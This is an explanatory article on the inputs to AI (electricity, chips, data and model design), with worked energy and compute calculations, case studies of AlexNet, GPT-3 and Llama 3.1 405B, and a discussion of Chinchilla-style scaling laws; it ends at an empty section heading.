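# Electricity, chips, data and language models: how they combine to drive the AI transition and which of them limits its pace

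## How electricity, chips, data and a language model produce cognitive work

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, finding the fault in a program or proving a theorem. It dates from the 1950s and for decades alternated between high hopes and disappointment. The present boom began when several inputs became plentiful in the same years. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, traces it to cheaper computing hardware, the mass of data that came with the internet, and better model designs. Electricity is another input. Data centres, the buildings full of computers where AI systems run, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. A conventional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), while a large AI site can draw 100 MW or more.

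Electricity, chips, data and a language model produce cognitive work only in combination. Chips need electricity to run and a model to do this work. A company makes the model once, and chips then run it every time someone uses it.

### What data contributes beforehand

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each layer of the network multiplies its input numbers by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sums (for instance, turning every negative result into zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The output is noise when the parameters are random, but with good parameters the same calculation can sort photographs or continue a sentence.

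A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. To write, the computer picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Large language models have billions of parameters, and nearly all these models use a design called the transformer, which can process all the tokens of an existing text at the same time.

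Training sets a language model's billions of parameters. The training program feeds the network a passage, compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would have made the right token more likely. It makes those changes and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. In this way the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and the usual structure of a legal argument, all stored as parameter values. The finished model runs without the training text.

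The cost of this follows from a simple count, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward run through the network costs 2 arithmetic operations per parameter. The backward run, which finds the changes, costs about twice that, or 4 more. Hence the first working formula:

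training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Compute here means the amount of calculation, measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is small for short texts and grows with longer ones. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the parameters in use count.

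Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) would need about 475 years, and 10,000 of them would need 17 days. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a recent frontier run used around 10^26 FLOP, and adds that companies' experiments and the models they never release take many times the compute of the final run.

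### One request, from power station to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a lease, and the answer is 500 tokens long, a little under 400 words. Using a trained model in this way is called inference. Turning electricity from a power station into the answer takes three conversions.

The first step turns electricity into arithmetic. Power reaches the data centre at high voltage, and transformers and converters bring it down to roughly one volt at the chip. There it drives billions of transistors, microscopic switches that carry out multiplications and additions by opening and closing in patterns. All of the energy ends up as heat, so the site needs more electricity to carry the heat away. Ostrovsky puts the chips' share at less than half of an AI data centre's power, while *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 50–70%. On either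 figure, running a chip takes much more electricity than its power rating suggests.

This worked example assumes that the chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and draws 1,700 watts (W), including its share of servers and cooling. These round numbers approximate Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) gives the H100 a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a power rating of 700 W for the chip alone, or up to about 1,500 W with overheads. The example therefore assumes about 40% of peak speed and slightly more power than Epoch AI's upper figure. At that rate, the chip performs about 235 billion FLOP per joule (one watt for one second).

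Next, arithmetic becomes tokens. The second working formula is the forward part of the first, since the parameters no longer change and there is no backward run:

inference compute per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The word "active" matters because many current models are mixtures of experts. Their designers divide much of the network into blocks, and the model uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The chip in the example can then produce 4 × 10^14 ÷ 2 × 10^11 = 2,000 tokens a second, and each token takes 1,700 ÷ 2,000 = 0.85 joules. The answer about the lease takes 425 joules, or 0.12 watt-hours (Wh), and a quarter of a second of the chip's time.

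This figure is idealised. Real chips generate tokens more slowly because memory, not arithmetic, limits that phase (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Epoch AI assumed 10% of peak speed and estimated that a 500-token answer from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, used about 0.3 Wh. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for models with more than 200 billion parameters.

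Both of those figures are estimates, so they should be checked against measurements. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, on Nvidia's newer B200 chip and measured 0.15 to 0.31 joules per token, depending on the task and on how many requests shared the chip. Scaling the idealised 0.85 joules down to 32 billion parameters gives 0.27 joules, which is within the measured range. The agreement is a little weaker than it looks, because the measurement covers only the chip and its memory and the B200 is more efficient than the chip in the example, but 0.85 joules is the right order of magnitude.

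The last conversion, from tokens to a completed task, varies the most. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. In Chung and colleagues' tests on the B200, an ordinary conversational reply averaged 717 tokens and 184 joules, while a reply to a hard problem, with this reasoning switched on, averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules. The second used about ten times the tokens but 25 times the energy, because long texts fill up the chip's memory, so the chip can handle fewer requests at once and uses more energy per token.

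Whether the extra tokens improve the results depends on the model. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that switching on reasoning raised energy use about 3.7 times on average, while the benefit varied strongly between model families. Most of the set-ups they tested also used several times more energy than some other set-up that scored at least as well, with medians of 2.6 to 4.8 times.

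Language models also use energy to process their input. Epoch AI estimated that a query uses around 2.5 Wh with a 10,000-token document attached, and almost 40 Wh with a 100,000-token one. This matters most for agents, systems that let a model work through a job in many steps, opening files, running programs and reading the results before the next step. Agents read and write more than chatbots do, so completing a task can use far more energy than answering a question.

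Put together, the chain is a product of three rates:

tasks per joule = (FLOP per joule) × (tokens per FLOP) × (tasks per token)

In the example, a kilowatt-hour is enough to generate about 4.2 million tokens, or roughly 8,500 answers of 500 tokens or 600 answers of 7,000 tokens. Better chips produce more tokens per kilowatt-hour, and models that use fewer tokens per answer produce more answers from the same number of tokens. The share of answers that complete the task depends largely on what training put into the parameters. If the model cannot do the task at all, that share is zero however much electricity it uses.

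### Why GPUs, and why moving data costs more than calculating

An ordinary processor, or CPU, suits programs in which each step depends on the one before. It has a modest number of fast cores, and much of its circuitry fetches instructions, predicts which way the program will branch and keeps the steps in order. A neural network hardly needs any of that circuitry. Each layer is mostly a matrix multiplication, a big table of parameters times a table of inputs, and the millions of small products inside it do not depend on one another, so a chip can compute them in any order or all at once.

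Engineers first designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to work out the colours of a screenful of pixels together. This requires the same calculation on many different numbers, so a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out one instruction at the same time. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that moving from CPUs to GPUs, and then to Google's more specialised TPUs, saves energy by spreading the overhead of the control circuitry over more arithmetic units. The more specialised chips are suited to fewer tasks.

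The saving appears even within a single GPU. Nvidia's recent chips contain general-purpose vector units and matrix units, which only multiply small matrices. For the A100, a 2020 chip, *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists 12.97 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation in the vector units and 0.70 in the matrix units, a factor of about 18.

A chip also needs good software to be useful. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, consider CUDA, Nvidia's mature software, the company's decisive advantage. AMD markets its rival MI300X at 1,307 trillion FLOP/s, but the chip reached about 620 in an independent test, which made it slower than Nvidia's lower-rated H100.

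The arithmetic takes so little energy that most of the difficulty is in getting the numbers to the processor. A large model's parameters do not fit on the processor, so they are kept beside it in stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The A100 uses about 105 picojoules to read one byte from HBM. A parameter usually takes up two bytes, so fetching it uses about 210 picojoules, 150 times the 1.4 picojoules the chip then uses to do the multiplication and addition.

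The newer H100 shows the same imbalance. Based on the figures used in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026), the fetch takes 187 picojoules and the arithmetic about 1. The two papers take their figures from the same measuring team, so they don't independently confirm each other. The fetch takes more energy because sending a bit means charging a wire, and longer wires take more energy to charge. Ho and colleagues note that transistors have come to use much less energy as they shrank, while a millimetre of wire takes about as much charge as it ever did.

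Suppose the H100 figures apply, and the chips read all 100 billion parameters from memory to write one token for one user. The reading alone would use 18.7 joules, about 22 times the idealised total of 0.85 joules, while the arithmetic would use 0.1 joules. Fetching each parameter once and using it for many requests before fetching the next reduces the reading energy per token. With 100 requests in such a batch, it falls to 0.19 joules.

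Both the idealised figure and the business of selling tokens depend on this kind of sharing. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut the energy per token to between a third and a fifth of what smaller batches use. But larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token, and every conversation in the batch needs its own memory, so a company cannot enlarge them indefinitely.

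### When one input runs short

A company that owned 100,000 of the chips in the example would need 170 MW to run them all, at 1,700 W each. If its site could supply only 120 MW, it could run about 70,600 of them. The other 29,400 would sit idle, and buying more chips would add nothing to output. One more megawatt would power another 588 chips and yield up to 1.2 million more tokens a second. Electricity would be the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits output, so that adding more of the other inputs does little or nothing.

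Chips and electricity are inputs in fixed proportion. Output follows whichever is scarcer:

tokens per second = 2,000 × the smaller of (chips installed) and (watts available ÷ 1,700)

Once the site has its 170 MW, more power is useless and chips become the limit instead of power. Which input limits AI therefore depends on the place and time. The same logic applies inside chip factories, because a processor without memory beside it is not a usable AI chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes production as growing only as fast as its slowest link.

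Other inputs can replace one another. The training formula multiplies parameters by tokens, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. A developer short of text can often use more parameters instead, and vice versa. The choice also affects quality. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) showed that the language model Gopher would have done better at a quarter of the size with four times the text.

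But only up to a point. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an equation for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, in terms of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D ]^α_D

N_c, D_c and the two α's are constants taken from experiments. If D stays fixed while N grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and the second doesn't change, so the loss levels off at (D_c/D)^α_D. In the experiments, an eightfold increase in parameters required about five times the data to avoid a penalty. Data and model size can therefore substitute for each other when both are adequate. When one is very scarce, they behave more like chips and power, and adding more of the other helps little.

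The proportions in which inputs combine also become more flexible over time. On a given day, 120 MW can run at most 70,600 of these chips. Over several years the owner can replace them with better ones, and Epoch AI finds that leading chips do roughly 40% more computation per watt each year. Most inputs that look fixed over a few months are more flexible over five years, so lead time, the delay between deciding to add an input and being able to use it, strongly affects how long a shortage lasts.

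For an outsider, the clearest sign that an input is the limiting one is often a rising price, because buyers are bidding for something that producers cannot quickly make more of. If the same part sells for twice last year's price, it is probably scarce. A higher price for a better product is not a sign of scarcity. The price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip does 17 times as much computation per dollar.

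A second sign is that buyers who accept the price still cannot get delivery, or must book years ahead. Leaders at most of the big AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI. Such statements are weaker evidence than actual delivery times. Order books can also mislead, because a worried customer may place the same order with several suppliers.

Third, other inputs stand idle, as when finished chips sit in a warehouse for lack of a grid connection, or a powered hall has no chips. This is the most direct evidence of the three, because it shows that more of the other input adds nothing. It is also the hardest to find, because companies seldom disclose that such expensive hardware is unused (the 29,400 chips would cost a billion dollars at the H100's release price). Idleness can also have other causes, such as a construction delay or a poor forecast,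 so it is the strongest evidence when the missing input is also expensive and hard to buy.

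## AlexNet and GPT-3: the first results that needed all the inputs at once

People usually cite a 2012 picture-recognition contest as evidence that AI took off because its inputs arrived together. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind the contest's collection of pictures, said in 2024 that three fundamental elements of modern AI "converged for the first time" there, as quoted on the website A History of AI. Princeton Engineering, where Li's work on the collection began, lists an algorithm, powerful hardware and enormous amounts of organised data as the components of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), but does not include electricity.

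If the claim is right, the lack of any one input should have put the result out of reach, and the result should have come shortly after the last input arrived. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, are documented well enough to check this.

### AlexNet

The contest drew on ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million pictures from the web. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, sorted the pictures into about 22,000 categories. Contestants received 1.2 million of the pictures, in 1,000 categories, and had to build a system that could label new ones. Earlier labelled collections typically held tens of thousands of pictures.

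*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters in eight layers, five of them convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of parameters at every position in a picture, so a grid that responds to an edge does so wherever the edge is. This keeps the number of parameters down and repeats the same multiplications at thousands of positions, which suits a GPU.

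Training took about 90 passes through the pictures, or five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards made for computer games. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the right label was not among the system's five best guesses. By that measure, the winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on all 15 million pictures. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, eight percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

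Electricity was not an obstacle. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, the computer stood in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, where he adjusted and retrained the network over a year. If the computer drew a full kilowatt, the six-day run would have used 144 kilowatt-hours, and a year of continuous training would have used less than 9,000.

Chips and pictures were both in short supply. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for a network as large as 1.2 million pictures could train, so Krizhevsky split the network across two cards. The network also overfitted, meaning it matched the training pictures too closely and did worse on new ones. The researchers countered this by training on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. Without these copies, they would have had to use a much smaller network. Still, the winning margin was comfortable,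 and a single-card version with about half as many grids had an error rate only 1.2 points higher, so one card would probably have been enough to win.

The table below gives a date for each ingredient. The dates come from the AlexNet paper's references, Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) and, for Nvidia's CUDA software, Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

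| Ingredient | Date |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, the backward run that finds how to change each parameter | 1963, with reinventions in the 1970s and 1980s |
| Convolutional networks | early 1980s; with backpropagation from 1989 |
| CUDA, which lets GPUs run programs other than graphics | 2006 |
| ImageNet | 2009; first contest in 2010 |
| Rectified units, which turn negative results into zero | 2010 |
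| Dropout, which switches off half of a layer's units at random during training | 2012 |

Of Li's three elements, the labelled pictures came last, three years before AlexNet's result. In an epilogue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Rectified units and dropout came later still, so not all of the algorithms had been ready for decades. But both techniques made up for scarce inputs. Rectified units saved chip time; in one test, a network with them learned six times faster than an equivalent one without them. Dropout reduced overfitting, as more pictures would also have done.

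### What the transformer changed

People had to label every picture in ImageNet. A language model can learn from anything people have written without that work, because the next word in the text serves as the label. But the usual language networks made poor use of GPUs.

Most of them were recurrent, processing a text one token at a time and carrying forward a running summary. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that each summary depends on the one before it. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps in a row, even with thousands of arithmetic units available, and the backward run is sequential too.

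Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence and kept only attention, a mechanism that earlier systems had mostly used alongside it. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying a token's query by the key of any other token gives a score for how relevant that other token is. The network turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. With the lists stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole step is:

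attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. The formula consists mainly of two matrix multiplications, and the result at one token doesn't depend on the result at an earlier one, so a GPU can process all positions in a text together. During training, a mask hides later tokens from each position, so one run over a 2,048-token passage can test a prediction at every position.

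The drawback is that the network compares every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. This matters little for single sentences. On English-to-French translation, the transformer scored 41.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, after training for 3.5 days on eight GPUs. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 41.29 and had used about 50 times as much compute.

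### GPT-3

GPT-3 has over a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, according to the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The training formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and the paper's own count is 3.14 × 10^23.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, estimated the electricity from OpenAI's measurements. They assumed 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips running for 14.8 days at about a fifth of their peak speed. Each chip drew 330 watts, including its share of the server, and the data centre added 10% for cooling and other overheads:

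10,000 × 330 W × 1.10 = 3.63 MW, which over 14.8 days comes to about 1,290 MWh

That is roughly 9,000 times the estimate for AlexNet's six-day run. But 3.6 MW is less than a conventional data centre draws, so the run did not need a special power supply. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost about $130,000.

The quantity of text wasn't the limit either. The team filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, down to about 410 billion tokens, and trained on less than half of them. High-quality text was scarcer, and the training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. The team was short of compute. When a software bug left some test questions in the training data, it could not afford to train the model again. Like Gopher, GPT-3 would probably have done better as a smaller model trained on more text.

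GPT-3 attracted attention because it could take on new tasks without further training. A user put a few worked examples in the prompt, the text a model receives as input, and the model continued the pattern. With such examples it got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The team found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training text, so memorised answers can explain very little of this. GPT-3 also answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test, against 68.0% for a system that had trained on the task and could search 21 million documents. Readers who tried to tell its 200-word news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

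GPT-3 failed at other tasks. It almost never reversed the letters of a word correctly, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

Brown and colleagues also trained smaller models on the same number of tokens, which is close to a controlled test of the effect of extra compute. The next largest model had 13 billion parameters and used about a fourteenth of GPT-3's compute. It solved two-digit additions and subtractions only half the time and scored below 10% on every other arithmetic task. So with the methods of 2020, a model needed compute on the scale of GPT-3's to match its arithmetic.

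### Whether hardware or ideas were scarce

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. The standard hardware was the CPU, which is poorly suited to multiplying large matrices. Researchers argued in the 1980s that neural networks would need massively parallel machines, and several groups built specialised hardware. But a new chip costs tens of millions of dollars and takes two to three years to develop, and these machines had no consumer market to pay for them, as GPUs did with video games.

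Her most concrete evidence is that Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Google's approach must have cost far more, but it worked, so the wrong hardware had made deep learning very expensive rather than impossible.

The rival view is that the inputs were available but too few people believed in the idea. Understanding AI credits the boom to three people who persisted despite widespread scepticism: Geoffrey Hinton with neural networks, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang with GPUs for uses beyond graphics, and Li with ImageNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because it used neural networks and so supposedly taught nothing about designing a vision system.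 According to Princeton Engineering, some computer scientists doubted that large amounts of training data would be useful. Entrants to the 2010 contest had ImageNet and could buy GPUs, but the best entry used other methods and still had an error rate of 28.2%.

The dates for AlexNet support Hooker's account. Researchers had been training convolutional networks with backpropagation for 20 years when ImageNet appeared, and AlexNet won only three years after ImageNet and programmable GPUs were both available. Other groups were training deep networks on GPUs by 2010, which suggests that the idea was not especially rare once the hardware was cheap. But her account needs to include data, because the labelled pictures arrived after usable GPUs, so hardware alone would not have been enough.

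The transformer fits the rival view better. It needed only eight GPUs and a set of translated sentences from 2014, so other researchers could probably have trained one a year or two earlier if they had thought of dropping recurrence. Even so, the idea succeeded because it suited GPUs, and Vaswani and colleagues developed it with GPUs in mind. By the time of GPT-3, compute was the scarce input again. Brown and colleagues describe their method as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2's.

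This history doesn't settle the matter. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and the best-known examples are ideas that failed at first but eventually succeeded. She also gives a more recent example, capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that chips tuned to transformers could hold back rival kinds of language model. Algorithms can also influence which chips succeed, since, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out, researchers can write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available and so create a market for them.

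### The comparison with steam and electrification

Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI, like mechanisation and electrification, raises productivity most when data, computing power and the way an organisation works change with it. AlexNet and GPT-3 likewise depended on more than one input.

The comparison works less well for energy. A steam engine turned fuel into mechanical power, so energy was both its main input and its product. More electricity would not have improved AlexNet or GPT-3. A trained model is also a file that its owner can copy, whereas every factory needed its own engine. But copying the file doesn't provide the chip time and electricity that every answer takes, so Makrehchi goes too far in inferring that AI drives the cost of one more cognitive task towards zero.

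Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, prefer to compare AI with writing, because AI works on language and knowledge. They add that steam and electricity took decades to spread, while OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. These figures measure different things, because factory owners had to install engines and reorganise production around them, while ChatGPT's users could open a web page on a device they already owned. The paper's mathematical model does not help identify a scarce input, because it represents AI as a multiplier on human ability and effort and has no term for chips or electricity.

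Makrehchi proposes a test that is more useful here. AI stays bounded, as earlier technologies were, as long as compute, energy and data limit it. It could plausibly break with that pattern if abundant compute and synthetic data (training data produced by models) remove those limits.

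## Llama 3.1 405B: what one training run consumed

Few developers publish what a large training run uses. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, so nearly all the inputs are known for a run that used 120 times as much compute as GPT-3's. The model was about level with OpenAI's GPT-4 when it came out, and at least one developer has since used more than ten times as much compute.

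### The bill

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the run, the model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. About half of the text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was code and 8% was multilingual. Every parameter is active for every token, because Meta thought a mixture of experts would make training less stable. (DeepSeek-V3, which is a mixture of experts, had a much cheaper run.) The training formula gives:

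6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees with Meta's own figure.

Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips. The model's parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and one H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Meta had to divide the model across many chips. It split the large matrices across the eight chips of a server and the layers across 16 servers, so that 128 chips held one copy. For most of the run, 128 copies worked on different passages at the same time (128 × 128 = 16,384). After every batch of about 16 million tokens, the copies had to combine their parameter changes before starting the next batch. At the speeds Meta reported, this happened about every six seconds.

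Chips that wait for one another run below their peak speed. Meta's chips each sustained 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s, or 38–43% of peak. At 40%, 16,000 chips perform 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the run would take 6 million seconds, or 70 days. Epoch AI puts the actual duration at 72 days. Meta lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the model, which would be 80 days on 16,000 chips. Interruptions and slower stages, such as training on long texts, probably explain most of the difference.

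Epoch AI estimates installed power at 1,700 W per chip including overheads, or 27 MW in total. Running at full load for 72 days would use 47 gigawatt-hours (GWh), and Meta's higher count of chip-hours raises the upper limit to 52 GWh. The chips alone, at their rated 700 W, would use 21.6 GWh. The true figure is probably between 22 and 52 GWh, since a data centre rarely draws its full installed power. Even at 47 GWh, the run would have used only 36 times as much electricity as the estimate for GPT-3, with 120 times the compute.

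At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 47 GWh costs $4.7 million. The 16,000 chips would have cost about $540 million at the H100's release price. If they last four years, 72 days of use accounts for $27 million of that, several times the electricity bill. So the price of electricity mattered little to Meta. Meta also needed a site that could deliver 27 MW continuously, which is harder to buy than the electricity itself.

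### Failures and power swings

In one 54-day period, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for instance to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 268 of them, software bugs 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned server maintenance 32. (The paper puts the GPU share at 58.7%, but its own counts give 64%.)

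The chips were fairly reliable. With 268 faults among 16,384 chips in 54 days, a single chip would fail about once in nine years. But every copy of the model waits for all the others, so one bad chip can halt the run. At the same failure rate, a run on 160,000 chips would stop about every 18 minutes.

Meta regularly saved the state of the model, so a restart lost only the work since the last save. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. More than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. The chips ran 1–2% slower in the midday heat.

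The waiting also strains the power grid. When thousands of chips pause together to exchange data, their power use drops sharply, then jumps back when they resume. Meta reported swings on the order of tens of megawatts, "stretching the limits of the power grid". According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), an H100 falls from 700 W to about 100 W when idle, which reduces demand on the grid by 667 W once power supply losses are included. The swing would be 11 MW for 16,384 chips, at the low end of Meta's description, and 67 MW for 100,000.

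The frequency of the power swings may matter more than their size. Training steps that last one to ten seconds, such as Meta's six-second batches, produce swings at 0.1 to 1 cycles per second, and large power grids have natural oscillations in the same range. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) analyses how regular swings at such a frequency can build up an oscillation between generators. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that some proposed data centres have failed to get permission because of this kind of instability.

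Engineers have workable remedies for these power swings. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply in each rack that turns the jumps into gradual changes. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives the chips pointless calculations during the pauses. This removed the swings completely, but it wastes electricity.

### How to divide compute between model and text

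To divide its 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP between parameters and text, Meta used a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to many small training runs in order to predict the results of a large one. The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which they trained over 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is again the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants from the experiments.

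With a fixed budget C = 6ND, a model with 1% more parameters has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters reduce the first penalty by α percent, and the missing tokens increase the second by β percent. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel out:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N, then doing the same for D, gives:

N = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

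If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so a training run with 100 times the compute should use a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents in three ways and got 0.46 to 0.50 for parameters and 0.50 to 0.54 for tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.73 and 0.27, which meant most extra compute should go into larger models.

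Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so the loss they measured partway through was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end at that point. This made short runs look less effective than they were.

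Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their result by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb for how much data to train on. But the comparison included only these two large runs.

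For Meta's training budget, 20 tokens per parameter would have meant about 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. Meta instead used 39 tokens per parameter. It described the 405B model as roughly the best size for its training budget alone, leaving aside the cost of running the model afterwards. That cost explains Meta's smaller models, which it deliberately trained for much longer than the scaling law recommends because smaller models are cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter version got around 1,900 tokens per parameter.

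Meta derived the higher ratio from experiments on its own text. It trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP, fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took the model size at the lowest point as the best. The best number of tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is the training budget in FLOP. Because the exponent is above one half, tokens should grow faster than parameters, so the ratio of tokens to parameters rises with the budget, by a factor of about 1.6 between the largest experiments and the final run. Extrapolating to the final run's budget, Meta arrived at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter.

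This extrapolation covers a factor of 3,800 in compute, so small errors grow. The constants printed in the paper give only about 10.5 trillion tokens at this budget, and raising the exponent by 0.008 would close the gap. Such an error probably did little harm, though, because the parabolas became flatter as budgets grew, so a model somewhat larger or smaller than the best one would have had almost the same loss.

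### What later work corrected

Hoffmann and colleagues' third estimate, based directly on the loss formula, did not match the other two well. For Gopher's budget, it gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, or about 60 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and traced the discrepancy to the fitting. The program had stopped too early, the published constants were rounded too heavily, and the stated error margins were far too narrow. With a better fit, the third method agrees with the others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concludes that the basic advice holds up.

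The exact numbers are less certain. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can significantly change the conclusions. It also finds that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work. A 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues, cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), reports systematic biases in parabola fits of the kind Meta used.

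The formula may also need to change. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents with the way Kaplan and colleagues linked model size and data. On one large set of runs, this halved the prediction error within the tested range but reduced it only slightly far outside that range, where developers most need a forecast. The safest reading is that model size and the amount of text should grow at roughly the same rate, and that the best ratio depends on the text and the training method. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that 20 tokens per parameter is right only if the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, ignoring the cost of using the model.

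### Apertus and the current frontier

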